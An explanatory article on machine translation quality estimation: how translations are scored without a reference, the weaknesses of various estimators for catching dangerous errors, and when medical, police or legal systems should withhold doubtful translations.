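# Machine translation quality estimation, and withholding doubtful translations in medical, police and legal encounters

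## What quality estimation is and why users need it

Quality estimation (QE) means predicting how good a machine translation is using only the original text and the translation, with no human translation for comparison. Translation companies use it to filter out poor output before delivery, and developers use it to measure their own systems, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, a survey of the field. It could also help a doctor, police officer or patient who cannot read one of the two languages and must decide whether to act on a translation.

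### The mistake that reads well

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The Italian means "We don't speak Italian." Researchers call the Italian text the source and the machine's English the output. A segment is the unit that receives a score, usually a sentence or a short paragraph.

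The output in this example is grammatical English and says something plausible, so a reader who knows no Italian cannot tell that it is wrong. An officer who believed it might call an Italian interpreter, the one kind of help the speakers had just ruled out. The same problem arises in the other direction. A doctor who types English into a phone and shows a patient the Vietnamese translation cannot read the translation, and the patient cannot read the original, so neither can compare the two to find a mistake.

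Translation researchers separate fluency (how well formed the output is) from adequacy (how much of the source's meaning it keeps). *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) points out that readers can judge fluency at once but discover a failure of adequacy only if they later learn of it some other way. The paper appeared a few months after Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a wrong Facebook translation. It calls fluent but wrong translations "misleading" and reports 434 of them among 43,911 segments (0.99%) from the 2016 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Those systems are long out of date, so the rate does not describe current ones, but the paper's findings on how readers react may still hold. In a pilot survey of 89 people, a clumsy translation reduced trust much more than a misleading one did, even though participants saw a correct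 human translation straight afterwards.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect decisions. They recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read short Spanish messages with English translations, rated the translations, and picked which of two pictures each message described. One message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs of many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture showed lettering on a floor, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall.

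Visitors with no Spanish did not notice any of the kinds of error, even the clumsy English that English speakers had caught when the researchers checked their materials. Misleading translations made these visitors choose the wrong picture more often, and visitors with some Spanish did no better. Only people who reported high proficiency kept their accuracy. The kind of error did not significantly affect how confident people felt. The size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, because the group with no Spanish had just 63 members and the task was a low-stakes game with errors that the researchers had selected or induced. But the explanation that Xiao and colleagues offer probably applies there too. They suggest that people relied on the translations without much belief in them because they could not check them and did not know what else to do.

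Some users improvise a check by backtranslation, translating the output back into their own language and comparing it with the original. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still dispute how sound this is.

### What an estimator gives the user

An estimator is any system that produces a QE score, label or error marking. For the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", it might return a score of 25%, the example Lavie and colleagues use. That falls between broken and flawed on the scale that WMT's human graders use, where 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect. An estimator can also mark the words at fault, here "I" and "Spanish". Older word-level systems do this by labelling every word OK or BAD, as Dinh and Niehues (2023) do in *Perturbation-based QE*. A program can then use the score and the marks to write a corrected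 text, "We don't speak Italian." A professional translator can make good use of that correction, but the officer, who knows no Italian, has no way to check it.

Many familiar measures of translation quality can't be used during a live conversation because they need a reference, meaning a human translation of the same source. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that the output shares with the reference. This works in a laboratory, where somebody has paid translators to work through a test set in advance. But when a patient has just spoken a sentence at the bedside, there is no human translation of it, and if there were, the doctor would use that instead of the machine's.

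### How people grade translations

Developers train most estimators on human grades, and researchers test them against such grades. A score of 25 is therefore a forecast of the grade a person would give. The score's usefulness depends on how people grade translations, and they use several methods.

In direct assessment, a grader scores the translation from 0 to 100. People use such scales differently, so organisers usually convert each grader's scores into distances from that grader's average. The method is quick, and WMT adopted it as its official measure in 2017. Its results depend heavily on who does the grading. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations from WMT 2020. The resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from that of the competition's own graders.

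Another approach measures the work of repair. An editor makes the fewest changes that turn the output into a correct translation, and the human translation error rate (HTER) is

HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the edited version.

HTER is the number of edits needed to correct a translation, divided by the number of words in the corrected sentence. Changing "I don't speak Spanish" to "We don't speak Italian" takes two replacements in a four-word sentence, so HTER is 2/4, or 0.5 (leaving out punctuation). If a machine drops one word from a warning and produces "Do take this medicine with alcohol", the editor inserts "not", the corrected sentence has seven words, and HTER is 1/7, or about 0.14. The second translation scores much better, even though it reverses the warning. HTER is a sensible measure for a company that pays editors, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an error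 is.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) starts from the errors themselves. Trained annotators mark each error, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and give it a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues set out, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or sits in a prominent place. A minor error is one that readers would notice without being misled. A major error costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1. Minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1, while a comma that changes the meaning (as in "Let's eat, grandma") counts as major. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and a hopelessly garbled segment costs 25 points outright. Applied to the Italian example, the sum might look like this:

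| In the output | Should be | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Italian | Major | −5 |
| I | We | Minor | −1 |
| ! | . | Minor punctuation | −0.1 |
| Total | | | −6.1 |

A stricter annotator could decide that "I" for "we" misleads the reader about who is speaking, mark it as a major error, and give a score of −10.1. Both readings of the guidelines are reasonable.

MQM is expensive because it needs trained experts, and its totals grow with the length of the text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a segment with two major errors, which scores −10. The same text written out twice scores −20, though the translation is no worse. In the paper's alternative, error span annotation (ESA), annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. In one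 example, the German translation of a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard turned the collards into cabbages and the chard into lard, and the annotator gave it 17. A translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used a German verb for typing something in for "entered" got 70.

Annotators took a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and most of the language pairs at WMT 2025 used ESA. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on efficient automatic evaluation, cites Contrastive ESA, a newer variant for grading several translations at once.

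None of these schemes gives a definitive score for a single sentence. Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM annotators to mark English–German translations that another professional team had already marked for WMT. The new team found 0.53 errors per segment, while the earlier team had found 3.37. When the new annotators repeated the task two months later, only about 30% of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones. Scores from two separate ESA groups had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the two MQM teams was 0.28, although those teams had also used different tools. Averaging over thousands of segments removes much of this variation, but that doesn't help a patient who needs to know whether one particular sentence was translated correctly.

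### Quality, confidence and harm

A quality score of 70% puts a translation slightly above "good" on the graders' scale. It is easy to misread as a 70% chance that the translation is correct, especially with the percent sign. A confidence score does estimate that chance, but it is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the translations that receive 0.9 are correct. An estimator can rank translations well without providing a well-calibrated confidence score.

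A translation with a good average score can still contain a dangerous error. If 99 of a patient leaflet's 100 segments are flawless and one recommends alcohol with the medicine, that one major error gives an average MQM penalty of 0.05. A leaflet with one awkward phrase in every segment averages 1, which is twenty times worse, but it would hurt nobody. The doctor needs to know the chance of a harmful error, a mistranslation that could change what a person does, consents to or is accused of.

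The standard grades do not record this. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" severity above major, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it, arguing that its definition often depends on context and that graders of general text would apply it subjectively. For example, translating "chard" as "lard" is a minor error in a gardening text but a serious one in a diet sheet for a patient who does not eat pork, and an annotator who sees only the text cannot know which reader it will reach. Dropping the category was reasonable for ranking translation systems, but an estimator trained on the resulting grades learns a single category for everything from a distorted news item to a reversed medical instruction.

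Designers also have to pick a threshold score and decide whether the system will withhold or flag translations that score below it. Withholding a translation means showing nothing and pointing the user to another route, such as a telephone interpreter. Flagging means showing the translation with a warning or with the doubtful words marked.

Users seem to prefer having doubtful translations flagged rather than withheld. Savoldi and colleagues cite work from 2010 by Miyabe and Yoshino in which blocking doubtful translations caused users discomfort, and other work by the same pair that found numerical quality indicators hard for lay people to interpret. This preference is not evidence that warnings are safer. When a translation is flagged, someone who cannot read the text must decide whether to trust it, and the museum visitors show how little information such a person has to go on. Withholding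 avoids that problem, but it also suppresses sound translations that happened to score low.

### From confidence estimation to language models

The field began with the question the doctor would ask, which is whether a translation is correct. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) tried to answer it for the output of Chinese-to-English systems, for both whole sentences and single words. It was not clear what "correct" should mean for a translation, so they had to propose several definitions.

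Later work graded translations instead of classifying them as right or wrong. In 2009 Lucia Specia and colleagues collected human scores for translations, described each sentence with hand-designed features, and trained a model to predict the score. WMT made quality estimation a separate competition in 2012. Neural networks then replaced the hand-designed features, and later models were built on pretrained language models. By early 2024 researchers were using large language models to score translations directly, though Zhao and colleagues judged that this did not yet beat the specialised estimators.

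In 2025, WMT merged its competitions for reference-based metrics and quality estimation. Large language models ranked first that year at judging which translation system is better overall, but did worse at grading individual segments, the task that matters at a bedside. WMT (2026) kept the merged format and made judging quality in context a main focus. The title of that year's findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators".

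Language models have also changed the kind of translations that estimators must score. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) used about 6,000 English segments, each with nine French machine translations and a final version that human editors had corrected. The language model DeepSeek-R1 came by far the closest to the final text, but an estimator from 2022 had ranked it only fifth of the nine on average. Part of DeepSeek-R1's lead may reflect the method, since comparison with an edited text favours whichever translation the editors started from.

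The same estimator's scores also tracked quality less closely for better translations. Their rank correlation with a reference-based score was 0.53 for one of the weakest systems and 0.33 for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that estimators lack the factual knowledge to assess terminology, which is where fluent medical or legal translations are likely to contain errors.

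## How a translation is scored without a reference

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. One method uses the probabilities that the translation system assigned to the words it chose. Another trains a model to imitate human graders. A language model can also list the errors, or a second translation system can translate the output back into the source language so that a program can check for changes. Each method tends to miss different errors, some of which matter far more than others to a patient or a suspect.

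### The translation system's own probabilities

A modern translation system writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the output so far. These numbers exist anyway, so using them costs almost nothing. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, take the average of their logarithms:

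average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

T is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the system gave the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave the second, and so on. Dividing by T stops long sentences from scoring worse just because they are long. The best possible value is 0, when every token has a probability of 1.

Take "Do take this medicine with alcohol", the warning that lost its "not". With invented probabilities, the sum might look like this:

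| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Do | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| take | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| this | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| medicine | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| with | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| alcohol | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Average | | −0.15 |

An average log-probability of −0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per word, which suggests a reliable translation. The system gave a much lower probability to the word where the warning was lost, but averaging it with five high-probability words hides the drop.

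Real outputs show the same problem. Fomicheva and colleagues give two English translations from Estonian, which graders scored at 62 and 1 out of 100. Their average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the system gave the much worse translation a slightly higher score. But the word probabilities in that translation varied widely, from very high for common function words to low for the words that carried the meaning. An estimator can therefore also use the spread of the word scores, or entropy, which measures how evenly the system divided its probability over the vocabulary at each step.

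Another remedy is to translate the same sentence many times and check whether the results agree. Fomicheva and colleagues did this using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units. They left it on during translation, at 30%, and ran each sentence 30 times. If a translation is reliable, switching off units at random should not change it much. One Estonian sentence was about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika, and the system's normal output was "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." Under dropout, the candle became a penny or a carpenter, and one version had a puzzle caught in "the chicken's gavel". For a sentence that the system translated well, the versions differed only in whether they described a "split" or a "gap" between viewpoints.

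A program can measure this disagreement by comparing the versions, or it can average the log-probability over the runs. For Estonian, averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.49 to 0.64. It also helped with unfamiliar text, where plain probabilities barely fell. But the runs can agree on a wrong translation. For example, a system that learned the wrong meaning of a drug name will probably repeat the error in all 30 runs.

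All of this requires access to the inside of the translation system, which a hospital using a commercial app does not have. The perturbation method of Dinh and Niehues needs only the ability to submit sentences. It replaces the source words one at a time, with 30 substitutes for each, and records which words of the translation change. In their example, "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", a system translated "spring" into German as "Quelle", a spring of water. When they replaced "John" with "Sam", the German switched to "Frühjahr", the season, although the man's name should have no bearing on that choice. Four source words influenced "Quelle", above the limit of two in the German set-up, so the method labels the word BAD.

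The test is clever, but it needs 180 extra translations for just six content words. It also checks only the words in the output, so it can't detect a "not" that the translation left out.

### When several wordings are right

A correct translation can get a low probability because other wordings are also correct. In *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, Dinh and Niehues (2026) use the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which can be translated equally correctly as "I will begin" or "I will start". A system trained on both versions splits its probability between them. If "I" gets 0.98, "will" 0.95 and "begin" 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.25, which is worse than the −0.15 of the reversed medicine warning. Each sentence has one word with a probability of 0.5. The other half could have belonged to "not" in the warning and belongs to a synonym here, but the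 average doesn't reflect that difference.

Dinh and Niehues trace the problem to two features of language models. The first is softmax, the final step of the computation, which makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so "begin" and "start" cannot both get 0.9. The second is that each training example has only one correct next word, and every other word counts as wrong, even a synonym.

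A method published in January 2026 leaves the original system unchanged and adds a second output layer, called the sigmoid head. A sigmoid function converts each token's raw score separately to a number between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so "begin" and "start" can both score 0.9. The score of the whole output is the product of the chosen tokens' scores.

At each position, the new layer learns that the word in the reference is right and that ten other words are wrong. Picking the ten at random works badly, because most words in a large vocabulary are so obviously wrong that the layer learns little from them. Picking them by how often they occur in the training data works better, but the layer may then be taught that "start" is wrong when the reference has "begin". So Dinh and Niehues exclude any word to which the original system already gives a dominant share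 of the probability. This exclusion raised the correlation with quality on a test set from 0.21 to 0.51 for one translation system and from 0.52 to 0.59 for another.

The sigmoid head beat plain probabilities in all the translation tests. It also beat a trained estimator on most of the biomedical test sets but lost to it on general text. The sigmoid head needs no human grades, which makes it attractive for medical language, where graded translations are scarce.

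The exclusion rule, however, cannot distinguish a synonym from a dangerous alternative. If the original system splits its probability between "not" and "take", the rule exempts both, and the new layer never learns that "take" is wrong at that position. The evidence is also limited to fairly small models. The two large language models in the study had 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and Dinh and Niehues were able to apply the method only to the last stage of the models' training.

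### Estimators trained on human grades

A trained estimator scores a translation using only the source text and the output. The usual point of comparison is CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) built for that year's WMT competition. It starts from an encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained on text in many languages. The program joins the output and the source into one sequence and feeds it to the encoder, which represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the encoder updates these vectors with information from all the other tokens in both languages, so the final vector for "Spanish" in the output can reflect the presence of "italiano" in the source. A marker at the start of the sequence also has a vector, which serves as a summary of the pair, and a small network turns that summary into a score.

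Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the human one. Rei and colleagues first trained on 657,000 graded translations in 24 language pairs, with references available as extra input. They then continued training on data with only the source and the output. Some versions learned to label each output word OK or BAD at the same time. For languages without official training data, 500 graded examples were enough to improve the scores. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger successor that can also mark error spans.

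Training a model to minimize the squared difference can hide rare but dangerous errors. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between ten translations. People would give nine of them a 95 and the tenth, which names the wrong drug, a 10. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 86.5, so training rewards the model for rating all ten as good translations despite the one-in-ten chance of disaster.

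Google's MetricX-25 does the same job, starting from the language model Gemma 3. Gemma 3 produces text from left to right, so a token's vector can't depend on the tokens after it. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 12-billion-parameter version as an encoder, in which each token's vector can depend on the whole input. They kept the original trained weights, averaged the vectors of all the tokens and added a layer that turns the average into a score.

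The input to MetricX-25 names the two languages, down to the national variety. That should help the model recognise when it is right to leave words unchanged, as in a translation from one dialect to another. The input also states whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score. The first stage of training uses direct assessments from 2015 to 2023, and the second mixes these with MQM scores. Both stages include artificial examples of bad translations that are too rare in WMT's data, such as those that leave something out or that read fluently but have nothing to do with the source.

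The weakness on good translations that Marmonier and colleagues found can be severe. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a scoring model on human error annotations and tested it on 4,806 Chinese–English segments. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human grades overall, but only 0.02 among the 2,592 segments with the best grades. Correlations always shrink when the range of grades narrows, but at 0.02 the scores were almost useless for telling which of those translations was better. A single score also doesn't show the user what is wrong with a translation.

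### Finding the errors first

Some estimators therefore look for the individual errors and work out the score from them. xCOMET, by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), has the same kind of encoder as CometKiwi, with two outputs. One predicts an overall score. The other tags every token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. The program joins neighbouring error tokens into spans, gives each span the worst tag inside it, and calculates

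penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score = (25 − penalty) ÷ 25, or 0 if the penalty is 25 or more.

If xCOMET tagged "I" as a minor error and "Spanish" as a major one, the penalty would be 6 and the span score 0.76. A sentence whose only fault is one critical error gets 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 on the span score alone would release it. A designer should therefore look at the tags too. xCOMET blends the span score with a directly predicted score, so the final number may differ.

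Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on about a million direct assessments and 176,000 segments with marked errors. Critical errors were rare in this material, so they created synthetic ones by replacing translations with random or loosely related sentences and by repeating short phrases up to ten times. A missing "not" is very different from these errors, although the training data also included a collection of translations with small planted errors. xCOMET tags only words that appear in the translation, so an omission may lower the overall score, but the tags can't show what is missing.

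GemSpanEval, the other system that Juraska and colleagues built, is a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, trained to list errors with a severity and a category for each. For an omission, it can quote the source words that have no counterpart in the translation. But a comma or a short word may occur several times in a sentence, so quoting it alone may not show where the error is. In one set of English–German annotations, the marked text was not unique for 21% of the errors. The model therefore learns to quote enough of the neighbouring words to identify a single place in the text.

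A general language model can also score translations from instructions alone, without being trained for the task. The first version of GEMBA, in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), prompted GPT models for a quality score without showing them any examples. Its successor, *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), gives GPT-4 three fixed examples and has it mark errors instead. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adapted that prompt so that the model also explains each error. One example in the adapted prompt shows how to record an omission by leaving the error span empty and naming the missing phrase, "the account holder", in the explanation.

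Examples like that one can be essential. GPT-4o reported no omissions until Wang and colleagues added an example of one to the prompt. In other respects the model was too strict. Without examples, it marked 3.29 errors per segment where human annotators had marked 1.59. Many of its annotations were defensible. For instance, it marked "The battery is working" as a major error because the Chinese meant that the battery was in use. But a system that withheld every translation with an error of this kind would withhold a large number of them. Wang and colleagues got closer to the human annotators by asking for a severity from 1 to 5 and discarding errors rated 1 or 2. They then used GPT-4o's annotations of about 31,000 segments to train smaller estimators, which cost much less to run.

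*TASER* (2025) uses reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reports that their scores agree better with human grades than those of ordinary language models. GEMBA V2, another prompted system from 2025, scores each segment ten times and combines the results to reduce random variation.

#### How much the prompt matters

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested these design choices one at a time. They had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations, then measured how well a model given each prompt found the same errors. They scored agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses errors or reports false ones. Without worked examples, a prompt with full definitions and short illustrations of each error type scored 39. Removing the illustrations lowered the score to 31, below the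 34 of a much shorter prompt. Long definitions may therefore make results worse if nothing shows how to apply them.

Worked examples helped only if they were good. Annotations from WMT lowered the score to 37. Two examples that several experts had agreed on, chosen to cover most kinds and severities of error, raised it to 45, or to nearly 46 when combined with the brief prompt. The experts agreed with one another at about the same level.

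GPT-5.4 found more of the errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms about severe ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than twice as many errors per segment as a human expert, and most of those marks matched nothing the experts had found. The best results came from running three different models and having one of them merge the reports. This cost about 17 cents per segment, compared with less than a cent for GPT-5.4 alone and nearly five dollars for a professional. But Popov and colleagues warn that both models and human experts tend to rate major errors as less severe than they are. Anyone releasing or blocking translations automatically would need to correct for that separately.

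Another way to improve a prompt is to control what the model reads. *FACET*, which Kim, Park and Kim (2026) entered in that year's WMT competition, prompts the same model three times. One pass checks accuracy using the source and the output, another checks fluency using the output alone, and a third checks the whole translated document for consistent names and terms. The program then adds up the severities of all the errors and makes the total negative, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6.

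A doctor needs a decision about a single sentence, and labelling its translation as error-free or not comes closer to that than scoring it. *Pterodactyl* focuses on this yes-or-no sorting at very low cost. But someone still has to decide how serious an error must be to disqualify a translation.

#### Rewarding the right explanation

Most training data contains only a grade for each translation, so a model can learn to predict grades without learning what was wrong. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tried to teach a model both the grade and the errors with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its better answers more likely. They collected 5,000 English segments with machine translations into Malayalam, a language of southern India for which no such data existed. Three annotators graded each translation and added short remarks. One source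 sentence said that a new tax would raise the price of air-conditioned and first-class train travel. The translation said only that train tickets would cost a little more. Two annotators noted the missing phrase, and the third wrote "Missed some parts".

The model answers with a grade, the types of error and a description. For every segment it produces four answers, and a program gives each of them a reward. In the best configuration the reward had four parts:

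| Part of the reward | Weight | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade in the right band | 0.30 | Human grade 40, model 55, one band off | 0.50 |
| Distance from the human grade | 0.30 | 15 points off | 0.85 |
| Overlap of error types | 0.25 | One right, one superfluous | 0.50 |
| Correct format | 0.15 | All parts present | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 0.68 |

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Adding a reward for the wording of the description made the grades worse, probably because the measure of similarity between descriptions was noisy.

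A small model trained this way reached a correlation of 0.571 with human grades, compared with 0.474 for CometKiwi, but its prompt included human annotators' remarks about the translation it was grading. Such remarks aren't available at a bedside, because nobody has read the translation yet. When Sindhujan and colleagues left out such hints, the correlation was 0.241, about half of CometKiwi's.

### Translating back and asking questions

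A backtranslation gives the doctor English text to read, unlike a score or marks in a Vietnamese text. Some users compare the backtranslation with the original by eye, but a program can also do this once a second translation system has turned the output back into English. One such measure, BT-Score, compares the words by their vectors, so "begin" and "start" count as nearly the same.

Translating the output back into the original language can hide an error, as the "hot spring" sentence shows. The German "in der heißen Quelle" wrongly puts John and his wife in a thermal bath. Its correct English translation is "in the hot spring", which matches the original word for word because English uses "spring" for both the season and the water source. A better second system would not reveal the error, because a perfect translation of "Quelle" in this sense still contains the word "spring".

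A poor second system can also hide errors by turning a garbled sentence into clean English based on its likely intended meaning, even though the patient still has the garbled version.

Translating back into the original language can also add an error. Suppose a system correctly translates a doctor's "Give your son one tablet" as "Dele una tableta a su hijo". "Su" can mean "your", "his" or "her", so the system that translates the Spanish back into English may return "Give his son one tablet", and the doctor would then reject a correct translation.

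Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, replace the comparison of whole sentences with questions about their content. Their method works in steps:

1. A language model breaks the English source into simple facts, 3.6 per sentence on average.
2. A second model discards any fact that the source does not support, which leaves about 3.1.
3. A language model writes questions that the source can answer, based on these facts.
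4. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
5. A program measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1, and averages over the questions.

For the instruction "Take two tablets a day and do not drink alcohol", the questions might be how many tablets to take and whether alcohol is allowed. If the translation lost the "not", both answers to the first question would be "two", but the answers to the second would be "no" and "yes", so the score would be 0.5. More usefully, the doctor could see that the alcohol question had failed.

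AskQE inherits the problems of backtranslation. Ki and colleagues accept that backtranslation is unreliable on its own, but they assume that a good system will rarely hide an error and will at worst add one, which would make the method too cautious rather than too lenient. That is plausible for most errors, but "spring" is an exception, however good the system is. A question about where John met his wife would get the answer "in the hot spring" from both the source and the backtranslation.

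Comparing the answers is also difficult. The simplest measure counts shared words, so "two tablets" and "two pills" score only 0.5 despite meaning the same. The questions can also miss errors that nobody thought to ask about. In tests with planted errors in English texts about COVID-19, AskQE responded clearly when a phrase's meaning had changed, but had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", which might matter to a doctor asking about pain.

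The scores separated minor from serious errors less clearly when the errors were real than when they were planted. Planted spelling mistakes averaged 0.82 and planted changes of meaning 0.50. In biomedical translations with real errors, segments with at most trivial faults averaged 0.74 and those with critical errors 0.69. Because these last two averages are so close, any threshold will misjudge many segments.

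Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation, without human participants. AskQE's best version agreed with the verdict implied by expert annotations 75.8% of the time, more than any other estimator they tried. A cruder rule that rejected a translation only when about five answers differed reached 74.2%. AskQE asks an average of 3.4 questions per sentence, so that rule must rarely have rejected a translation. The best version may therefore be only a little better than accepting nearly every translation. AskQE's more promising feature, which the simulation did not test, is probably that a doctor can read the questions and judge whether the failed one matters.

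### When the input is speech

People in a clinic or at a roadside mostly talk, and many translation apps turn their speech into text before translating it. Estimators can also work in two steps, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a text estimator compares it with the translation. *SpeechQE* (2024), which set out quality estimation for speech as a separate task, calls this a cascade.

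A speech recognition error can make the cascade fail completely. Suppose a nurse says "fifteen milligrams", the recogniser outputs "fifty" and the system translates "fifty" correctly. An estimator that uses the same transcript gives the translation a high score because the two match. An automatic backtranslation check also misses the error because it compares "fifty" with "fifty". The nurse could catch the error by reading the transcript on the screen. But when the patient speaks, the transcript is in a language the nurse cannot read, so only the patient could notice an error.

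Some newer systems translate speech directly and never produce a transcript, so a cascaded quality estimator has to run a speech recogniser just to get one. If the recogniser mishears a sentence that the system translated correctly, the estimator will score the translation too low.

Hesitations in transcripts also cause false alarms. In trial runs of FACET, Kim and colleagues found that the language model flagged "um" and "uh" as errors, along with the different ways translations rendered them. They added an instruction to ignore hesitations and repeated interjections.

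An end-to-end estimator takes the recording itself as input instead of a transcript. *SpeechQE* built one by joining a speech encoder to a large language model. *HydraQE* (2026) starts with a model already trained for speech recognition, combines information from the recording and the translation, and passes the result to several output layers, each trained on a different kind of label. *HydraQE* reports that end-to-end systems can outperform cascades while being simpler and more efficient. In principle they could catch the "fifty", because the recording still contains "fifteen".

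How well they learn this depends on those labels, and human grades for translated speech are scarce. *HydraQE* supplements them with deliberately corrupted translations and with scores from text-based estimators, but those scores may carry over some of the blind spots that the end-to-end design should remove.

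## Decision theory: when withholding a translation pays

The best threshold for withholding a translation depends on how likely a harmful error is, how much harm it would do, and how bad it would be to go without the translation.

### The reject rule

Suppose a translation has a probability p of containing a harmful error, and such an error costs C. Releasing the translation then costs p × C on average. Withholding it costs W, the delay and expense of reaching an interpreter, whether or not the translation was sound. The system should therefore release it only if

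p × C < W, which is the same as p < W ÷ C.

C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. The rule depends only on how many times worse an error is than withholding, so neither needs a value in money. If a hospital considers a harmful error 50 times as bad as a call to an interpreter, it should withhold every translation with more than a 2% chance of containing such an error.

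How much worse a mistranslation is than a call to an interpreter varies from sentence to sentence. A mistake in "The toilet is on the left" might be only twice as bad as a call, so the system should release the translation unless it is more likely wrong than right. A mistake in a question about drug allergies might be 1,000 times as bad, so the system should withhold the translation if the chance of an error is above 0.1%. A single threshold for the whole conversation will be too strict for the directions or too lax for the allergies.

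Even a sound translation can involve some loss, such as the time it takes to read. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general threshold, which subtracts that loss from both W and C before dividing.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Chow's rule compares p with a fixed limit, so p has to be accurate. An estimator that always reports a quarter of the true risk ranks translations perfectly, but it reports 1% when the true risk is 4%. If releasing a wrong translation is 50 times as bad as withholding a translation, the limit is 2%, so the system releases this one even though releasing it is, on average, twice as bad as withholding it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

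*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the limit a case falls, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. With a limit of 2%, the decision is the same whether the true risk is 10% or 40%.

A developer can also start from a score that is not a probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that any score that ranks cases correctly by risk leads to the same best decisions, provided the developer adjusts the threshold to match. The ranking alone does not determine the threshold, so bilingual experts have to label a sample of translations before the developer can find the score at which about 2% are harmful. This amounts to calibrating the estimator at a single point.

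Calibration cannot fix a bad ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the usual calibration methods rarely change the order of the cases, because they only stretch or compress the scale. If a translation that reverses a dosage instruction gets the same score as a hundred accurate ones, the system must release all of them or none, whatever probability the developer assigns to that score.

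### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a threshold does:

coverage = translations released ÷ all translations

selective risk = harmful translations released ÷ translations released

Coverage and selective risk usually rise together, as the risk–coverage curve shows. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts a set of labelled translations from the least to the most doubtful according to the estimator, then releases them one by one and plots the selective risk at each step. At full coverage, the risk is the overall rate of harmful errors. An estimator that guessed at random would give a roughly flat line at that height, since the translations it released would be no safer than the rest. With a perfect estimator, the curve would stay at zero until only harmful translations were left.

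Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between a real curve and the perfect one to causes including ranking mistakes, too little data, and new cases that differ from the training data. Some uncertainty is also unavoidable, as with the ambiguous "su hijo".

A designer can use the curve without assigning costs to errors, either by setting a maximum selective risk and releasing as many translations as that limit allows, or by setting the coverage and minimizing the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same procedure as Chow's costs, in which the designer releases translations starting with the least risky and stops at a point that depends on the approach.

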